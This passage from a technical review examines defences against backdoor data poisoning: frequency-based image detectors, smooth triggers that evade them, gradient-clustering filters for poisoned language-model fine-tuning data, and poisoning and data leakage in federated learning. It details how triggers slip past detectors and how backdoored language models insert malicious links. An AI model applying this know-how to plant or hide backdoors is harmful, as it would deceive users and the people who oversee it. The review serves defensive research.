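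Detection improved as images got wider. The researchers resized the PubFig images to ten widths between 32 and 224 pixels, trained a linear classifier at each width, and got satisfactory results above about 160 pixels. Larger images have more high-frequency coefficients in which a trigger can leave a trace. Most photographs outside research datasets are wider than 160 pixels, which helps the detector. However, PubFig contains only faces, and clean spectra may vary more in a collection of mixed subjects.

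### Moving the detector to other images

A defender who suspects a dataset is poisoned may have no clean images from it, and might train the detector on a public dataset instead. Zeng and colleagues tested this by training detectors on CIFAR-10, GTSRB or both, then testing them on other traffic signs, such as the Chinese signs in TSRD. They also tried tuning each detector with 100 clean images from the new dataset and an altered copy of each image. The table gives approximate false positive rates, again calculated from the formula.

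| Trained on | Tested on | Without tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 63% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | TSRD | 76% | 25% |
| GTSRB | TSRD | 71% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 and GTSRB | TSRD | 61% | 29% |

Without tuning, the CIFAR-10 detector flagged at least 96% of the GTSRB images with each trigger, a higher rate than the GTSRB detector achieved for some triggers. But it also flagged nearly two thirds of the clean signs. Ordinary traffic signs seem to have abnormal spectra by the standards of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. This is plausible because a sign consists of flat colours with sharp borders, much like a pasted patch.

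Training the detector on images of a similar subject still left many false positives. The detector trained on German signs flagged 71% of clean Chinese signs, only slightly fewer than the one trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. Combining the two training sets helped before tuning but gave no clear advantage afterward.

Tuning reduced detection in one case, the blended cartoon on GTSRB, from 96.2% to 45.7%. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to the large difference between the two datasets. They conclude that a defender without the original training data can use public datasets and still get satisfactory results. Their figures support this only if the defender also has some clean images of the kind under inspection, and even then the detector flags between a sixth and a third of clean images.

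### How many flagged images are poisoned

Half of the images in each test set contained a trigger, compared with 1% (500 of 50,000) in the earlier example. If those 500 images carry the white square, a detector with the same error rates as on CIFAR-10 would flag about 450 of them (90.5%) and about 1,140 of the 49,500 clean images (2.3%). Only 28% of the flagged images would be poisoned, and about 50 poisoned images would stay in the dataset.

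That may still be worthwhile. Losing 1,140 clean images out of 49,500 should do little harm to most models, and Spectral Signatures would discard far more. The 50 poisoned images left behind may also be too few to plant the backdoor again, as in one Spectral Signatures test, although that test used a different trigger. Someone checking the flagged images by hand would look at about 1,600 instead of 50,000.

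The number of clean images lost for each poisoned one caught grows quickly with the false positive rate. At the 12% rate found on GTSRB, the defender would lose about 6,000 clean images to catch some 460 poisoned ones. At 63%, the detector would flag about 31,000 clean images and be useless as a filter. The defender could reduce false positives by flagging only the images with the highest scores, which would miss more poisoned ones, but the published results cover a single threshold.

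Detectors that use a trained model's features also flag many clean images when few images are poisoned. When Yang and colleagues put 500 BadNets images into CIFAR-10, their detector flagged about 490 of them (98.2%) and about 505 clean images (a false positive rate of 1.02%). Another detector, PSBD, which measures how predictions shift when parts of the network are switched off at random, found all 500 but also flagged about 5,600 clean images. The frequency detector's results fall between these two, and it doesn't need a trained model, but the experiments differ too much for a strict ranking.

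The choice of clean examples matters for these methods as well. *SAGE* (2026) compares training images with a few examples verified as clean or poisoned. In tests with 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, it wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images when the verified clean examples covered all classes equally, but about 1,500 to 2,200 when they were drawn without regard to class. As with the frequency detector on unfamiliar traffic signs, clean images look suspicious when the reference set has too few similar images.

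### Smooth triggers

An attacker can also choose a trigger that varies slowly from pixel to pixel. By linearity, such a trigger adds almost nothing to the high-frequency coefficients. It does change the low-frequency coefficients, but these are large in natural images and differ greatly between images, so a small addition is hard to detect.

Zeng and colleagues tested their own detector against triggers of this kind. The smooth trigger remained effective even though it avoided high frequencies. On GTSRB, with 10% of the training set poisoned, its attack success rate was 97.86%, and accuracy on clean images was 97.42%, compared with 97.45% for a network without the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 97.25%, and clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

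The original detector flagged only 55.31% of the GTSRB images with the smooth trigger. Using it to reject inputs reduced attack success to 40.97%, so the backdoor still worked. Retraining the detector on images with the smooth trigger raised the detection rate to 85.53%. Attack success fell to 13.27% when the retrained detector was used to reject inputs, and to 13.03% when it was used to clean the training data.

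The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of flagged images that are actually poisoned. The score was 0.664 before retraining and 0.863 after. If half of this test set was clean, as in the others, these scores imply false positive rates of about 11% and 13%, so detection improved with only a small increase in the share of clean images flagged.

Retraining the detector on one smooth trigger does not always help it detect another. On CIFAR-10, the researchers first retrained it on images with an ordinary pattern blurred with a filter. It then detected that pattern with 95.67% accuracy but failed on other blurred patterns and on the stronger smooth trigger from the attack above. Retraining on the stronger trigger gave broader protection. The detector reached 82.49% accuracy on that trigger and flagged an average of 89.37% of images with blurred patterns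 it had never seen.

The blurred patterns are the weaker attack, with an average success rate of 75.54% and a noticeable loss of clean accuracy. Zeng and colleagues explain the result by where the images lie in the detector's final layer. Images with the stronger trigger were closer to the clean images than those with any blurred pattern. A boundary that separates the clean images from the closest group will therefore tend to separate them from the more distant groups too.

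This result shows generalisation from a strong smooth trigger to weaker ones. The experiments do not test a second strong trigger that the detector had not been trained on, or an attacker who designs a new trigger after studying the retrained detector, so a defender who retrains on one strong trigger cannot assume that the detector will catch the next. Retraining also removes the advantage of detecting tampering without examples of the attack, because the defender now needs examples of smooth triggers. It left detection of the older triggers largely unaffected.

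Smooth triggers also caused problems for Meta Neural Analysis, a different type of defence that trains a classifier on many clean and backdoored models to detect backdoors in new ones. Its AUC on models with the smooth backdoor was 0.0776. The AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5, and a value near zero means that the detector ranked almost all such pairs the wrong way round. Adding smooth triggers to its training raised the AUC to 0.694, but accuracy was still only 42.85%.

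### Filtering frequencies instead of detecting them

Some defences try to remove the trigger from each input instead of flagging the input. The simplest version discards a fixed range of frequencies with a low-pass, band-pass or high-pass filter. This works only if the trigger is in the discarded range, and *Don't FREAK Out* (2023) points out that an attacker can place a trigger at any frequency.

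*Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) searches for the right frequency range by trial and error. The defender can only submit images to the model and observe the predicted label. The first of the method's two stages shrinks the image, then enlarges it with a neural network trained to restore detail. If the predicted label changes, the method assumes that resizing destroyed a trigger and returns the resized image. This stage is already a kind of frequency filter, because a smaller grid of pixels cannot represent the highest frequencies in the original.

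If the label stays the same, the method moves to the second stage, where it applies the Fourier transform to the resized image and divides the frequencies into concentric bands, from low to high. It then removes one band at a time, rebuilds the image and runs the model on the result. If removing a band changes the label, that band may have contained the trigger. If this happens for several bands, the method chooses the one with the highest frequencies, since removing it damages the picture's content least. If the label never changes, the method treats the image as clean and returns the original.

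One of the ten attacks tested uses a low-frequency trigger, which should survive blurring and shrinking. On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with no defence. It still succeeded 96.8% of the time after a defence that shrinks and pads the image, and 74.8% after one that blurs the image and restores it with a diffusion model. With Lite-BD, the success rate was 1.6%, and the model gave the correct label to 89.3% of the triggered images. The Lite-BD figures are for both of its stages together, so they do not show how much of the improvement is due to the frequency filtering.

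Other results are less consistent. On CIFAR-10, the SIG attack still succeeded 35.6% of the time with one of the two enlarging networks that Miah and Bi tried, compared with 1.1% with the other. The higher figure is surprising because SIG adds a sine wave to the image, which should be an ideal target for a filter that removes one band at a time. On GTSRB, the BadNets patch still succeeded 54.4% of the time with the first network and 46.5% with the second. A sharp patch spreads over many frequencies, as the four-pixel example showed, so removing a single band may leave enough of it to activate the backdoor.

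The method also lowers accuracy on clean images. It detects a trigger by checking whether resizing or filtering an image changes its label, but the label of a clean image can also change if this processing removes a detail that the model relies on. The method then returns the damaged version. With the first network, average accuracy on clean images fell from 93.3% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.7% to 73.4% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. This loss is the counterpart of a detector's false positive rate.

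### Frequency screening in recent reviews

Recent reviews describe frequency analysis as useful against some triggers but unreliable as a general test. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that inspecting selected frequency bands can reveal concentrated trigger energy that is invisible in the pixels. It also warns that methods tuned to compact, visible patches can fail badly on blended triggers, frequency-domain triggers and triggers that differ from image to image. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) identifies low-frequency triggers as particularly hard to detect by image filtering.

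The attacks most often used to test defences do little to expose this weakness. Abad and colleagues found that BadNets and Blend were the most common, and both leave high-frequency traces in the tests described above. They recommend choosing attacks that are hard to detect in different ways, including in the frequency domain. Only nine of the 183 papers they surveyed reported any measure of how well the attack was hidden.

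The large comparisons by Abad and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues include no detector that works on image frequencies, so they do not independently test the 98.5% figure. Yang's group did test nine detectors that use a trained model against FTrojan, an attack that plants its trigger by changing an image's DCT coefficients. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the images poisoned, eight of the nine found more than 95% of the poisoned images. On CIFAR-100 at the same rate, six found at least 99% and two found none. The model still has to respond to a trigger designed in the frequency domain, and detectors can use that response to find the poisoned images.

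## Transforming the model's response to each sample

A backdoored model responds to its trigger even when an image detector misses it, so some methods apply the frequency transform to the model's response instead of the sample.

### How FREAK compares an image with clean ones

In *Don't FREAK Out*, Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues (2023) introduced FREAK, a detector that checks images as a trained classifier receives them. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes each wave in an image by its magnitude (how strong the wave is) and its phase (where its crests lie). For every frequency, FREAK computes how much the score of the predicted class would change if the magnitude changed slightly. For a row of $N$ pixels, this sensitivity is

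$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial |X_k|} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} g_j \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi jk}{N}+\varphi_k\right),$$

where $f$ is the score, $|X_k|$ and $\varphi_k$ are the magnitude and phase of wave $k$, and $g_j$ is the rate at which the score changes with pixel $j$. The values $g_j$ are the model's response to the image, and the sum is large when they rise and fall in step with the wave. In a linear model they would be the same for every image. In a deep network they depend on which neurons the image activates, so a trigger can change them.

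FREAK marks the positions of the 5,000 largest sensitivities with ones and all other positions with zeros, then adds up the ones within small blocks of neighbouring frequencies. It compares the resulting map with the average map of 32 clean images using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the amount of work needed to rearrange one distribution into another.

To learn which distances are normal, the defender computes them for another 128 clean images and fits a Gaussian distribution to them. FREAK flags a new image if the log-likelihood of its distance is more than one standard deviation from the average for the clean images. If the clean distances followed a one-dimensional Gaussian, this rule would flag about 12% of clean images. The measured rates are much lower, so a defender has to measure the false positive rate instead of calculating it from the threshold.

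The method needs 160 clean images, compared with the 50,000 that Zeng and colleagues used to train their CIFAR-10 detector. But the defender also needs a model that has already learned the backdoor, and enough access to compute its gradients.

### Which triggers FREAK detects

Hammoud and colleagues tested FREAK against seven attacks on ImageNet classifiers. The first three in the table plant triggers by changing an image's frequency coefficients, and the other four change its pixels.

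| Attack | Trigger | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CYO | Changes at the frequencies that most affect a network | 99.3% | 1.6% |
| FTrojan | Changes at middle and high frequencies | 100% | 1.4% |
| FIBA | Low-frequency content of a second picture | 90.2% | 5.3% |
| BadNets | Small patch | 96.6% | 2.7% |
| SIG | Sine wave over the whole image | 84.5% | 4.7% |
| Blend | Faint copy of a second picture | 9.1% | 3.9% |
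| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 2.3% | 2.0% |

The share of poisoned training images is unclear, because the paper gives it as 5% in one place and 10% in another.

FREAK flagged images warped by WaNet hardly more often than clean ones. It also did poorly on Blend, although the image detector of Zeng and colleagues found at least 96% of images with a blended cartoon. Hammoud's group explain the weaker result on FIBA by the fact that a clean network also relies on low frequencies, so the sensitive frequencies change less when the trigger is present. The same may be true of Blend, since most of a second picture's energy is also at low frequencies. FREAK may miss WaNet because warping moves existing content around and adds no fixed pattern at particular frequencies.

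A stricter threshold reduces false positives but also lowers detection, by an amount that depends on the attack. Raising the limit from one standard deviation to four reduced detection of CYO only to 96.1%, with a false positive rate of 0.4%, but reduced detection of FIBA to 65.0%. Doubling the size of either clean set made little difference, so more clean images would probably not improve detection where it is weak.

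Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, report that a low-amplitude trigger did not produce the frequency anomaly that FREAK expects.

The sensitivity map can also guide a filter. Hammoud and colleagues set the most sensitive frequencies of CIFAR-10 images to zero and trained a network to fill them in. Replacing 25% of the frequencies reduced FTrojan's success rate from 100% to 0.85% and clean accuracy from 92.8% to 91.1%. A fixed low-pass filter reduced the attack's success rate to 7.1% but left clean accuracy at 32.7%, because it removes the same frequencies from every image regardless of how much the model relies on them. The sensitivity-guided filter performed much worse on ImageNet.

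### Why text needs a different method

A language model receives text as a list of token identifiers, which are arbitrary numeric labels for words or parts of words. If a vocabulary assigns 10 to "good", 11 to "awful" and 5,000 to "great", then "good" is numerically much closer to "awful" than to "great". Renumbering the vocabulary would change the DCT of a sentence without changing the text, so the coefficients could not reliably reveal a trigger. FREAK's approach doesn't transfer directly either, because one cannot change a word slightly and see how the output responds.

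A model's response to text contains ordinary numbers. During training, each example produces a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the weight change that would reduce the error on that example. Two examples that would change the weights in similar directions have similar gradients, regardless of how the vocabulary is numbered.

### How GraCeFul clusters gradients

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, used these gradients to clean a training set before fine-tuning a language model on it. Their method, GraCeFul, computes one gradient per example for the output layer, the matrix $W$ that turns the model's internal features into a score for every token in the vocabulary. With the usual training loss, this gradient is, up to a constant factor,

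$$g = \sum_t (p_t - y_t)\,h_t^{\mathsf T}.$$

The sum runs over the tokens the model learns to predict. At position $t$, $h_t$ is the vector of internal features, $p_t$ contains the predicted probabilities, and $y_t$ has a one for the correct token and zeros elsewhere. The result is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token and one column per feature. An unexpected token produces large values in its own row because the model gave it a low probability.

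GraCeFul applies a two-dimensional DCT to this matrix and keeps the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, or 1/64 of the coefficients. For Llama-2-7B, whose matrix is 32,000 tokens by 4,096 features, that reduces about 131 million numbers to about 2 million. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation across the examples, then reduces the remaining numbers to 32.

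Next, the method groups the examples by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each example in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups, measured by cosine distance, until two remain. The method then discards the smaller group, assuming that less than half of the data is poisoned.

The defender needs no clean examples and no estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. But the method has no step for concluding that the data is clean, so it would discard part of a clean dataset.

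### GraCeFul's detection rates and cost

The tests used two language models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, and four question-answering datasets with 3,401 to 5,000 training examples each. In each test, 10% of the examples were poisoned. The triggers were four rare words, a fixed sentence ("I watch this 3D movie"), or two ordinary words that activated the backdoor only when both appeared in the right parts of the prompt. The attacker's response was always the correct answer followed by a phrase telling the reader to click a malicious link.

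On Llama-2-7B, GraCeFul found 87.4% to 89.1% of the poisoned examples in the WebQA dataset and at least 98.4% in the other three. The results on Vicuna-7B were similar. Wu and colleagues report F1 scores instead of false positive rates, but these scores are consistent with the detection rates only if GraCeFul flagged almost no clean examples in any of the 24 tests. The image detectors discussed so far all had much higher false positive rates.

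Models fine-tuned on the filtered data had an attack success rate of 0% in every test, even on WebQA, where the method missed up to 43 of about 340 poisoned examples. As with Spectral Signatures, removing most of the poison was enough. However, the researchers count only exact matches with the expected response, so a slightly altered malicious phrase might not count, and they describe their success rates as lower bounds. Clean accuracy usually stayed within two percentage points of the undefended model's. It was stable up to a poisoning rate of 25% and fell sharply above 30%, where filtering leaves fewer clean examples.

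The main comparison was with CUBE, which trains the model on the poisoned data for one pass and then clusters its internal features. The results below are for CoQA with the sentence trigger, with counts calculated from the published detection rates and F1 scores.

| | No defence | CUBE | GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples removed, of 500 | 0 | 500 | 499 |
| Clean examples removed, of 4,500 | 0 | about 1,980 | 0 |
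| Minutes to filter the data | – | 114 | 40 |
| Minutes to train afterwards | 252 | 120 | 234 |
| Clean accuracy | 72.3% | 69.1% | 71.5% |

GraCeFul adds 22 minutes to undefended training, or about 9%. CUBE takes less time overall, but only because it leaves so little data to train on. GraCeFul's memory use is a bigger problem than its running time. Even after truncation, the coefficients for 5,000 examples take up about 40 gigabytes at four bytes per coefficient, and Wu's group lists memory as one of the method's two main limitations. The other is that the defender needs the model's weights, so the method can't be used on models available only through an online service.

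### Whether GraCeFul needs the DCT

Wu and colleagues attribute the separation to differences between clean and poisoned gradients in the frequency domain, but their experiments do not test this because none removes only the DCT. They compare three clustering algorithms, all of which work, and gradients from three layers. Gradients from the two layers at the end of the network work, but those from the layer at the start fail. Their comparison with CUBE's features does not isolate the effect of the DCT, because it compares transformed gradients with untransformed features.

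There are good reasons to doubt that the transform matters. As with Spectral Signatures, an orthonormal DCT without truncation would not change the result. Truncation favours useful information only if neighbouring entries of the gradient matrix are related, but its rows follow the numbering of the vocabulary and its columns that of the model's features, both of which are arbitrary. The researchers cite a computer-vision paper to justify keeping the low frequencies, but pixels, unlike these entries, have a meaningful order.

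The method could still work well with an arbitrary ordering. If the difference between clean and poisoned gradients is spread over all the coefficients, keeping 1/64 of them will usually preserve enough of that difference to separate the groups. In that case the DCT compresses the gradients, and a random selection of coefficients might work equally well.

A simpler explanation for the high detection rates is that the poisoned responses in these attacks are so similar. The correct answers average only about five tokens, and the attacker adds the same longer phrase to each poisoned one, so most of the tokens in a poisoned response are identical across examples. By the formula above, these shared tokens add large values to the same rows of every poisoned gradient, because a model that has not yet been fine-tuned assigns a low probability to a malicious link after a trivia answer. Short, plausible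 and varied poisoned responses would produce gradients with much less in common, but the published tests do not include such an attack.

Clustering raw gradients compressed to the same size by another method would show how much the DCT contributes. GraCeFul is strong evidence that per-example gradients can reveal poisoned text, but until someone runs that test, it is only weak evidence that the DCT helps.

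### Spectral bias

Spectral bias partly motivated GraCeFul, and Fereidooni and colleagues also cite it in support of analysing weights. In spectral bias, "frequency" describes how quickly a model's output changes as its input changes, not how quickly brightness changes across an image. A patch with sharp edges has strong high-frequency coefficients, but the rule "every image with this patch is a speed-limit sign" can still be a slowly varying function.

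Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* by training a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves from 200 evenly spaced points. The waves had frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, and the network learned the slower ones first. The order was the same when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest, so the network was not simply learning the strongest waves first.

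They then added small random changes to the weights of a trained network. The fast waves deteriorated much more than the slow ones, which suggests that a network needs precisely tuned weights to represent rapid variation. This is consistent with their analysis, which found that, for the type of network they studied, a small change in the weights affects the output less at higher frequencies, so gradient descent corrects errors there more slowly.

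For real data, the researchers trained networks to distinguish two classes of handwritten digits from MNIST and added a wave to the target values as noise. Slowly varying noise harmed performance on new images because the network learned it easily. When the noise varied rapidly, the network learned the true classes first and the noise later, so its error on new images fell and then rose.

Later work supports the bias in more realistic settings. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved that training can be split into separate components, each with its own speed. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, very large networks learn the more slowly varying components more easily. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) note that most earlier evidence came from theory and simplified experiments.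 They also found spectral bias in modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Evidence that backdoors are low-frequency functions

None of these experiments involved a backdoor. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the connection to backdoors in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, which has the same first author as GraCeFul. They trained BERT-Base, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using data poisoned with either rare words or a fixed sentence.

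A full Fourier transform is impractical for a function with thousands of inputs, so they used local averages. Each text $i$ has an embedding $e_i$, the list of numbers by which the model represents its tokens, and an output $y_i$. The low-frequency part of the output is a weighted average over all the texts, in which similar texts count most:

$$y_i^{\text{low}} = \frac{\sum_j y_j\, e^{-\|e_i-e_j\|^2/2\delta}}{\sum_j e^{-\|e_i-e_j\|^2/2\delta}}, \qquad y_i^{\text{high}} = y_i - y_i^{\text{low}}.$$

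The constant $\delta$, set to 4, determines how far the average reaches. If similar texts have similar outputs, the average is close to $y_i$ and little remains for the high-frequency part.

Wu and Zhang's group applied this method separately to clean texts and to texts with the trigger. On the triggered texts, almost all the output was low-frequency throughout training, and the high-frequency share was typically about a hundredth of its size on clean texts. The low-frequency error also fell much faster on triggered texts. The researchers conclude that models learn backdoors quickly because backdoors are low-frequency.

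Several earlier studies had observed in other ways that models learn backdoors quickly, so this finding is well supported. The explanation is less certain, because the low-frequency result is close to automatic for any backdoor with a single target. Such a backdoor gives every triggered text the same label. Once the model has learned this, any average over triggered texts equals that label, so the high-frequency part is zero. Measuring clean and triggered texts separately also leaves out the change from a clean text to the same text with a trigger, where the output has to switch labels and may do so abruptly.

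Another, more direct explanation for the speed is that the trigger is one feature that recurs in every poisoned example and always predicts the label, while the words that make a review positive or negative differ from one review to the next. Spectral bias may be another way of describing this difference, but the experiments don't separate the two explanations. The frequency measurements cover only one model, one dataset and two simple triggers, although the researchers got similar results when they repeated the learning-speed analysis on BERT-Large and Llama-2-7B.

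### Using spectral bias to limit learning

The same paper introduced MuScleLoRA, a training method that tries to keep a model from learning a backdoor. It does not detect poisoning, so the poisoned examples stay in the dataset unidentified.

The method freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation that limits how much the model can learn. It also multiplies some of the signals inside the added part by factors such as 4, 8 and 12, which makes rapidly varying functions easier to learn. For example, $\sin(8x)$ varies quickly with $x$, but a network that receives $u = 8x$ has to learn only $\sin(u)$. The aim is to help the model learn the clean task before the backdoor can dominate.

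The last part, gradient alignment, uses 96 or 128 trusted clean examples. If $g$ is the gradient from the suspect data and $g_c$ the gradient from the trusted examples, the model updates its weights with

$$\hat g = (1-\mu)\,\frac{|g\cdot g_c|}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c + \mu\, g.$$

For the BERT and RoBERTa models, $\mu$ rises from 0 to 0.1 during training. For GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7B it stays at 0, so every update points in the direction of the trusted gradient, and the suspect data affects only the update's size. MuScleLoRA in effect fine-tunes these larger models on 128 clean examples.

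The table shows how much each part contributes on BERT-Base. SST-2 is the set of film reviews, and AG News is a set of news articles in four categories.

| Parts used | SST-2, rare words: attack success | Clean accuracy | AG News, fixed sentence: attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 91.3% | 100% | 92.8% |
| Low-rank adaptation | 65.6% | 89.1% | 100% | 89.1% |
| Low-rank adaptation and scaling | 42.8% | 87.6% | 99.9% | 89.6% |
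| Low-rank adaptation and alignment | 24.9% | 83.2% | 4.1% | 84.9% |
| All three | 12.9% | 86.5% | 3.9% | 87.7% |

Scaling is the only part based on frequencies. It helps on SST-2, but with scaling alone, the attack still succeeds almost every time on AG News. When alignment is also used, scaling mainly adds about three points of clean accuracy. Most of the protection therefore comes from the trusted examples.

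The method also assumes that the clean task has a higher frequency than the backdoor. When the trigger was a biblical writing style, the attack still succeeded 33.2% of the time on SST-2 with BERT-Base and 39.0% with Llama-2-7B. Wu and colleagues suggest that this subtler trigger gives the backdoor a higher frequency, so scaling also helps the model learn the backdoor.

MuScleLoRA did worse when the GraCeFul researchers tested it on question answering with Llama-2-7B. On FreebaseQA it stopped the rare-word attack, but clean accuracy fell from 63.5% to 39.9%. On the NQ dataset the same attack still succeeded 82.7% of the time. Training with MuScleLoRA on CoQA took 849 minutes, more than three times as long as ordinary training.

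## Why sample-level detection needs the raw data

All the detectors described so far need the suspect samples themselves as input, but they differ in what they compute and in what else the defender must have.

| Detector | Suspect samples | Labels | Clean references | Model | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE | Whole training set | Yes | None, but an estimate of how much poison there is | Trained on the suspect data | No |
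| Image detector of Zeng and colleagues | One image at a time | No | Thousands of images (50,000 for CIFAR-10) | None | No |
| FREAK | One image at a time | No | 160 images | The suspect model, after training | Of the predicted class's score, with respect to the image |
| GraCeFul | Whole training set | Yes, the target responses | None, but less than half the data may be poisoned | A language model before fine-tuning | Of each example's error, with respect to the output layer |

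### Building a detector and running it

A defender needs data to build a detector and data to run it on. The defender can build one from public images. Zeng's group trained a detector on CIFAR-10 and used it on traffic signs, although it flagged most clean signs until the group tuned it on 100 clean signs. FREAK's reference images are harder to replace with public ones because they show how the model being checked responds to normal inputs for its task.

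Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and GraCeFul use the suspect data for both purposes. They try to detect an unusual minority within the dataset, so they need no clean examples but need many suspect samples in one place.

A sample-level detector must examine the samples themselves, because clean photographs from the web cannot show whether a photograph on someone's phone contains a trigger. In federated learning, a server could arrange this without collecting private images by training a detector on public photographs and sending it to every client. This protects the model only if the clients run the detector honestly and discard the images it flags.

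### How the FreqFed paper describes earlier defences

Fereidooni and colleagues' method, FreqFed, filters client updates by their low-frequency coefficients. When they introduced it, the only existing poisoning defence they knew of that used frequency analysis was the detector of Zeng and colleagues. They say that detector cannot work in federated learning because it requires access to the data samples, including those with triggers.

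They are right that whoever runs the detector must hold the images, which a federated server does not.

However, they misdescribe how Zeng's group trained the detector. The training data consisted of clean images and randomly altered copies, but they write that it included samples with a backdoor trigger. Their description fits only the later retraining on smooth triggers. This matters because anyone can alter public images at random, but examples of a real trigger have to come from an attack.

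The claim that no other frequency-based defence existed is also wrong. FREAK appeared in March 2023, and the FreqFed paper cites a preprint from August of that year, so its authors were still working on it after FREAK was public. *Don't FREAK Out* lists earlier attempts to disrupt frequency-based triggers with JPEG compression, smoothing filters or an autoencoder, although most of these try to remove a trigger instead of detecting it. In the same section as the claim, the FreqFed paper even compares FreqFed with a method by "Li et al." that uses a frequency transform, but gives no reference for it.

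FreqFed also makes the narrower claim that it is the first method to apply frequency analysis to model weights in order to combine client updates safely. These earlier defences don't contradict that, since they all work on samples or on a model's response to samples.

### What a federated server receives

In each round of federated averaging, each client sends the server a set of weights and reports how many examples it used. For the CIFAR-10 network in the FreqFed experiments, each set contains about 2.7 million weights.

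The server could ask each client to screen its data first, but a malicious client could skip the check, report that it found nothing, or screen one dataset and train on another. The server has no data to check the report against. Fereidooni and colleagues also assume that a malicious client can behave honestly in some rounds and attack in others, so a client that behaves well in one round may still attack in the next.

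Even an honest inspection of every client's data could miss an attack, because a malicious client can send poisoned weights without using any poisoned samples. In one attack that Fereidooni's group tested, malicious clients send arbitrary weights, so the attack is visible only in the updates. When 49% of the clients did this and the server had no defence, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.0% to 31.2%.

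### How updates leak data

Sending updates instead of data does not guarantee privacy. According to *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), many studies have shown that a motivated server can often reconstruct clients' data from individual updates.

The output-layer gradient from the section on GraCeFul shows how this can happen. For a single predicted token, the gradient is

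$$g = (p-y)\,h^{\mathsf T},$$

where, as before, $p$ is the model's prediction, $y$ marks the correct token and $h$ is the vector of internal features. The row for the correct token is a negative multiple of $h$, because its probability is below one. Every other row is a positive multiple. Anyone who receives this gradient can therefore identify the token from the one row that points the opposite way, and can also recover the direction of $h$.

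An ordinary update mixes the effects of many examples over many training steps, which makes those examples harder to reconstruct. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, conclude that reconstruction attacks are inherently limited in practical local training settings. The risk therefore depends on how clients train, and is greatest when an update reflects only a few examples.

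### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation addresses this leak by letting the server learn the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, for every weight. One client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 2 and 4 and do their arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits.

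| Client | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +30 (with B), +45 (with C) | 80 |
| B | 2 | −30 (with A), +12 (with C) | 84 |
| C | 4 | −45 (with A), −12 (with B) | 47 |

The values sent look random, but they add up to 211, or 11 modulo 100, which is the true total. Real systems round the weights to whole numbers and use a much larger modulus. *DisAgg* (2026) gives $2^{32}$ or more as a standard choice, with a negligible effect on the model's performance.

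If client B disconnects before sending its value, its masks with A and C no longer cancel. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) explains that clients can prepare for this with secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that any $T+1$ of them, but no fewer, reveal it. The remaining clients can then supply enough pieces for the server to remove the leftover masks.

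This protection can fail. If clients add up their updates in small groups and all but one member of a group drop out, the group's total is the remaining client's update. A malicious server can also design the model it sends out so that every client except its victim returns zero for certain weights. The totals for those weights are then the victim's values.

Secure aggregation hides malicious updates as well as honest ones. Since the DCT is linear, the server can still compute the DCT of the total, but it cannot compare one client with another. According to *CQSA* (2026), this limits the server's ability to detect misbehaving clients. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) recommends combining secure aggregation with anomaly detection or with aggregation rules that resist poisoning. That may be difficult, because *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic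 Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) says it is unclear whether such rules are compatible with existing protocols, which mainly compute sums. FreqFed compares individual updates, so in its published form it needs them unmasked, and clients have to accept the risk of leakage.

One alternative is to judge only the combined model. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), clients measure the current model's error on their own data and report it to the server. The server uses these reports to adjust the reputations of the previous round's clients, and it chooses the most reputable clients for the next round. This works with secure aggregation, but it relies on what clients report. It also suits untargeted poisoning better than backdoors, since a backdoor may barely change the error on clean data.

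### How ProtegoFed screens data on the clients

Honest clients can also hold poisoned data. A company that fine-tunes a language model on its users' conversations may unknowingly collect poisoned examples from a malicious user. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) study a group of such organisations that train a model together. They assume that the server and all the clients are honest and willing to cooperate, and that only the data may be poisoned.

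GraCeFul works poorly when each client runs it on its own small dataset. Zhao's group divided WebQA among ten clients and poisoned 10% of the examples with rare trigger words. With a Llama model, GraCeFul found only 48.8% of the poisoned examples, compared with at least 87% when Wu and colleagues ran it on the whole dataset. Zhao's published F1 score implies that GraCeFul also discarded about 36% of all the data, so it did only slightly better than random selection.

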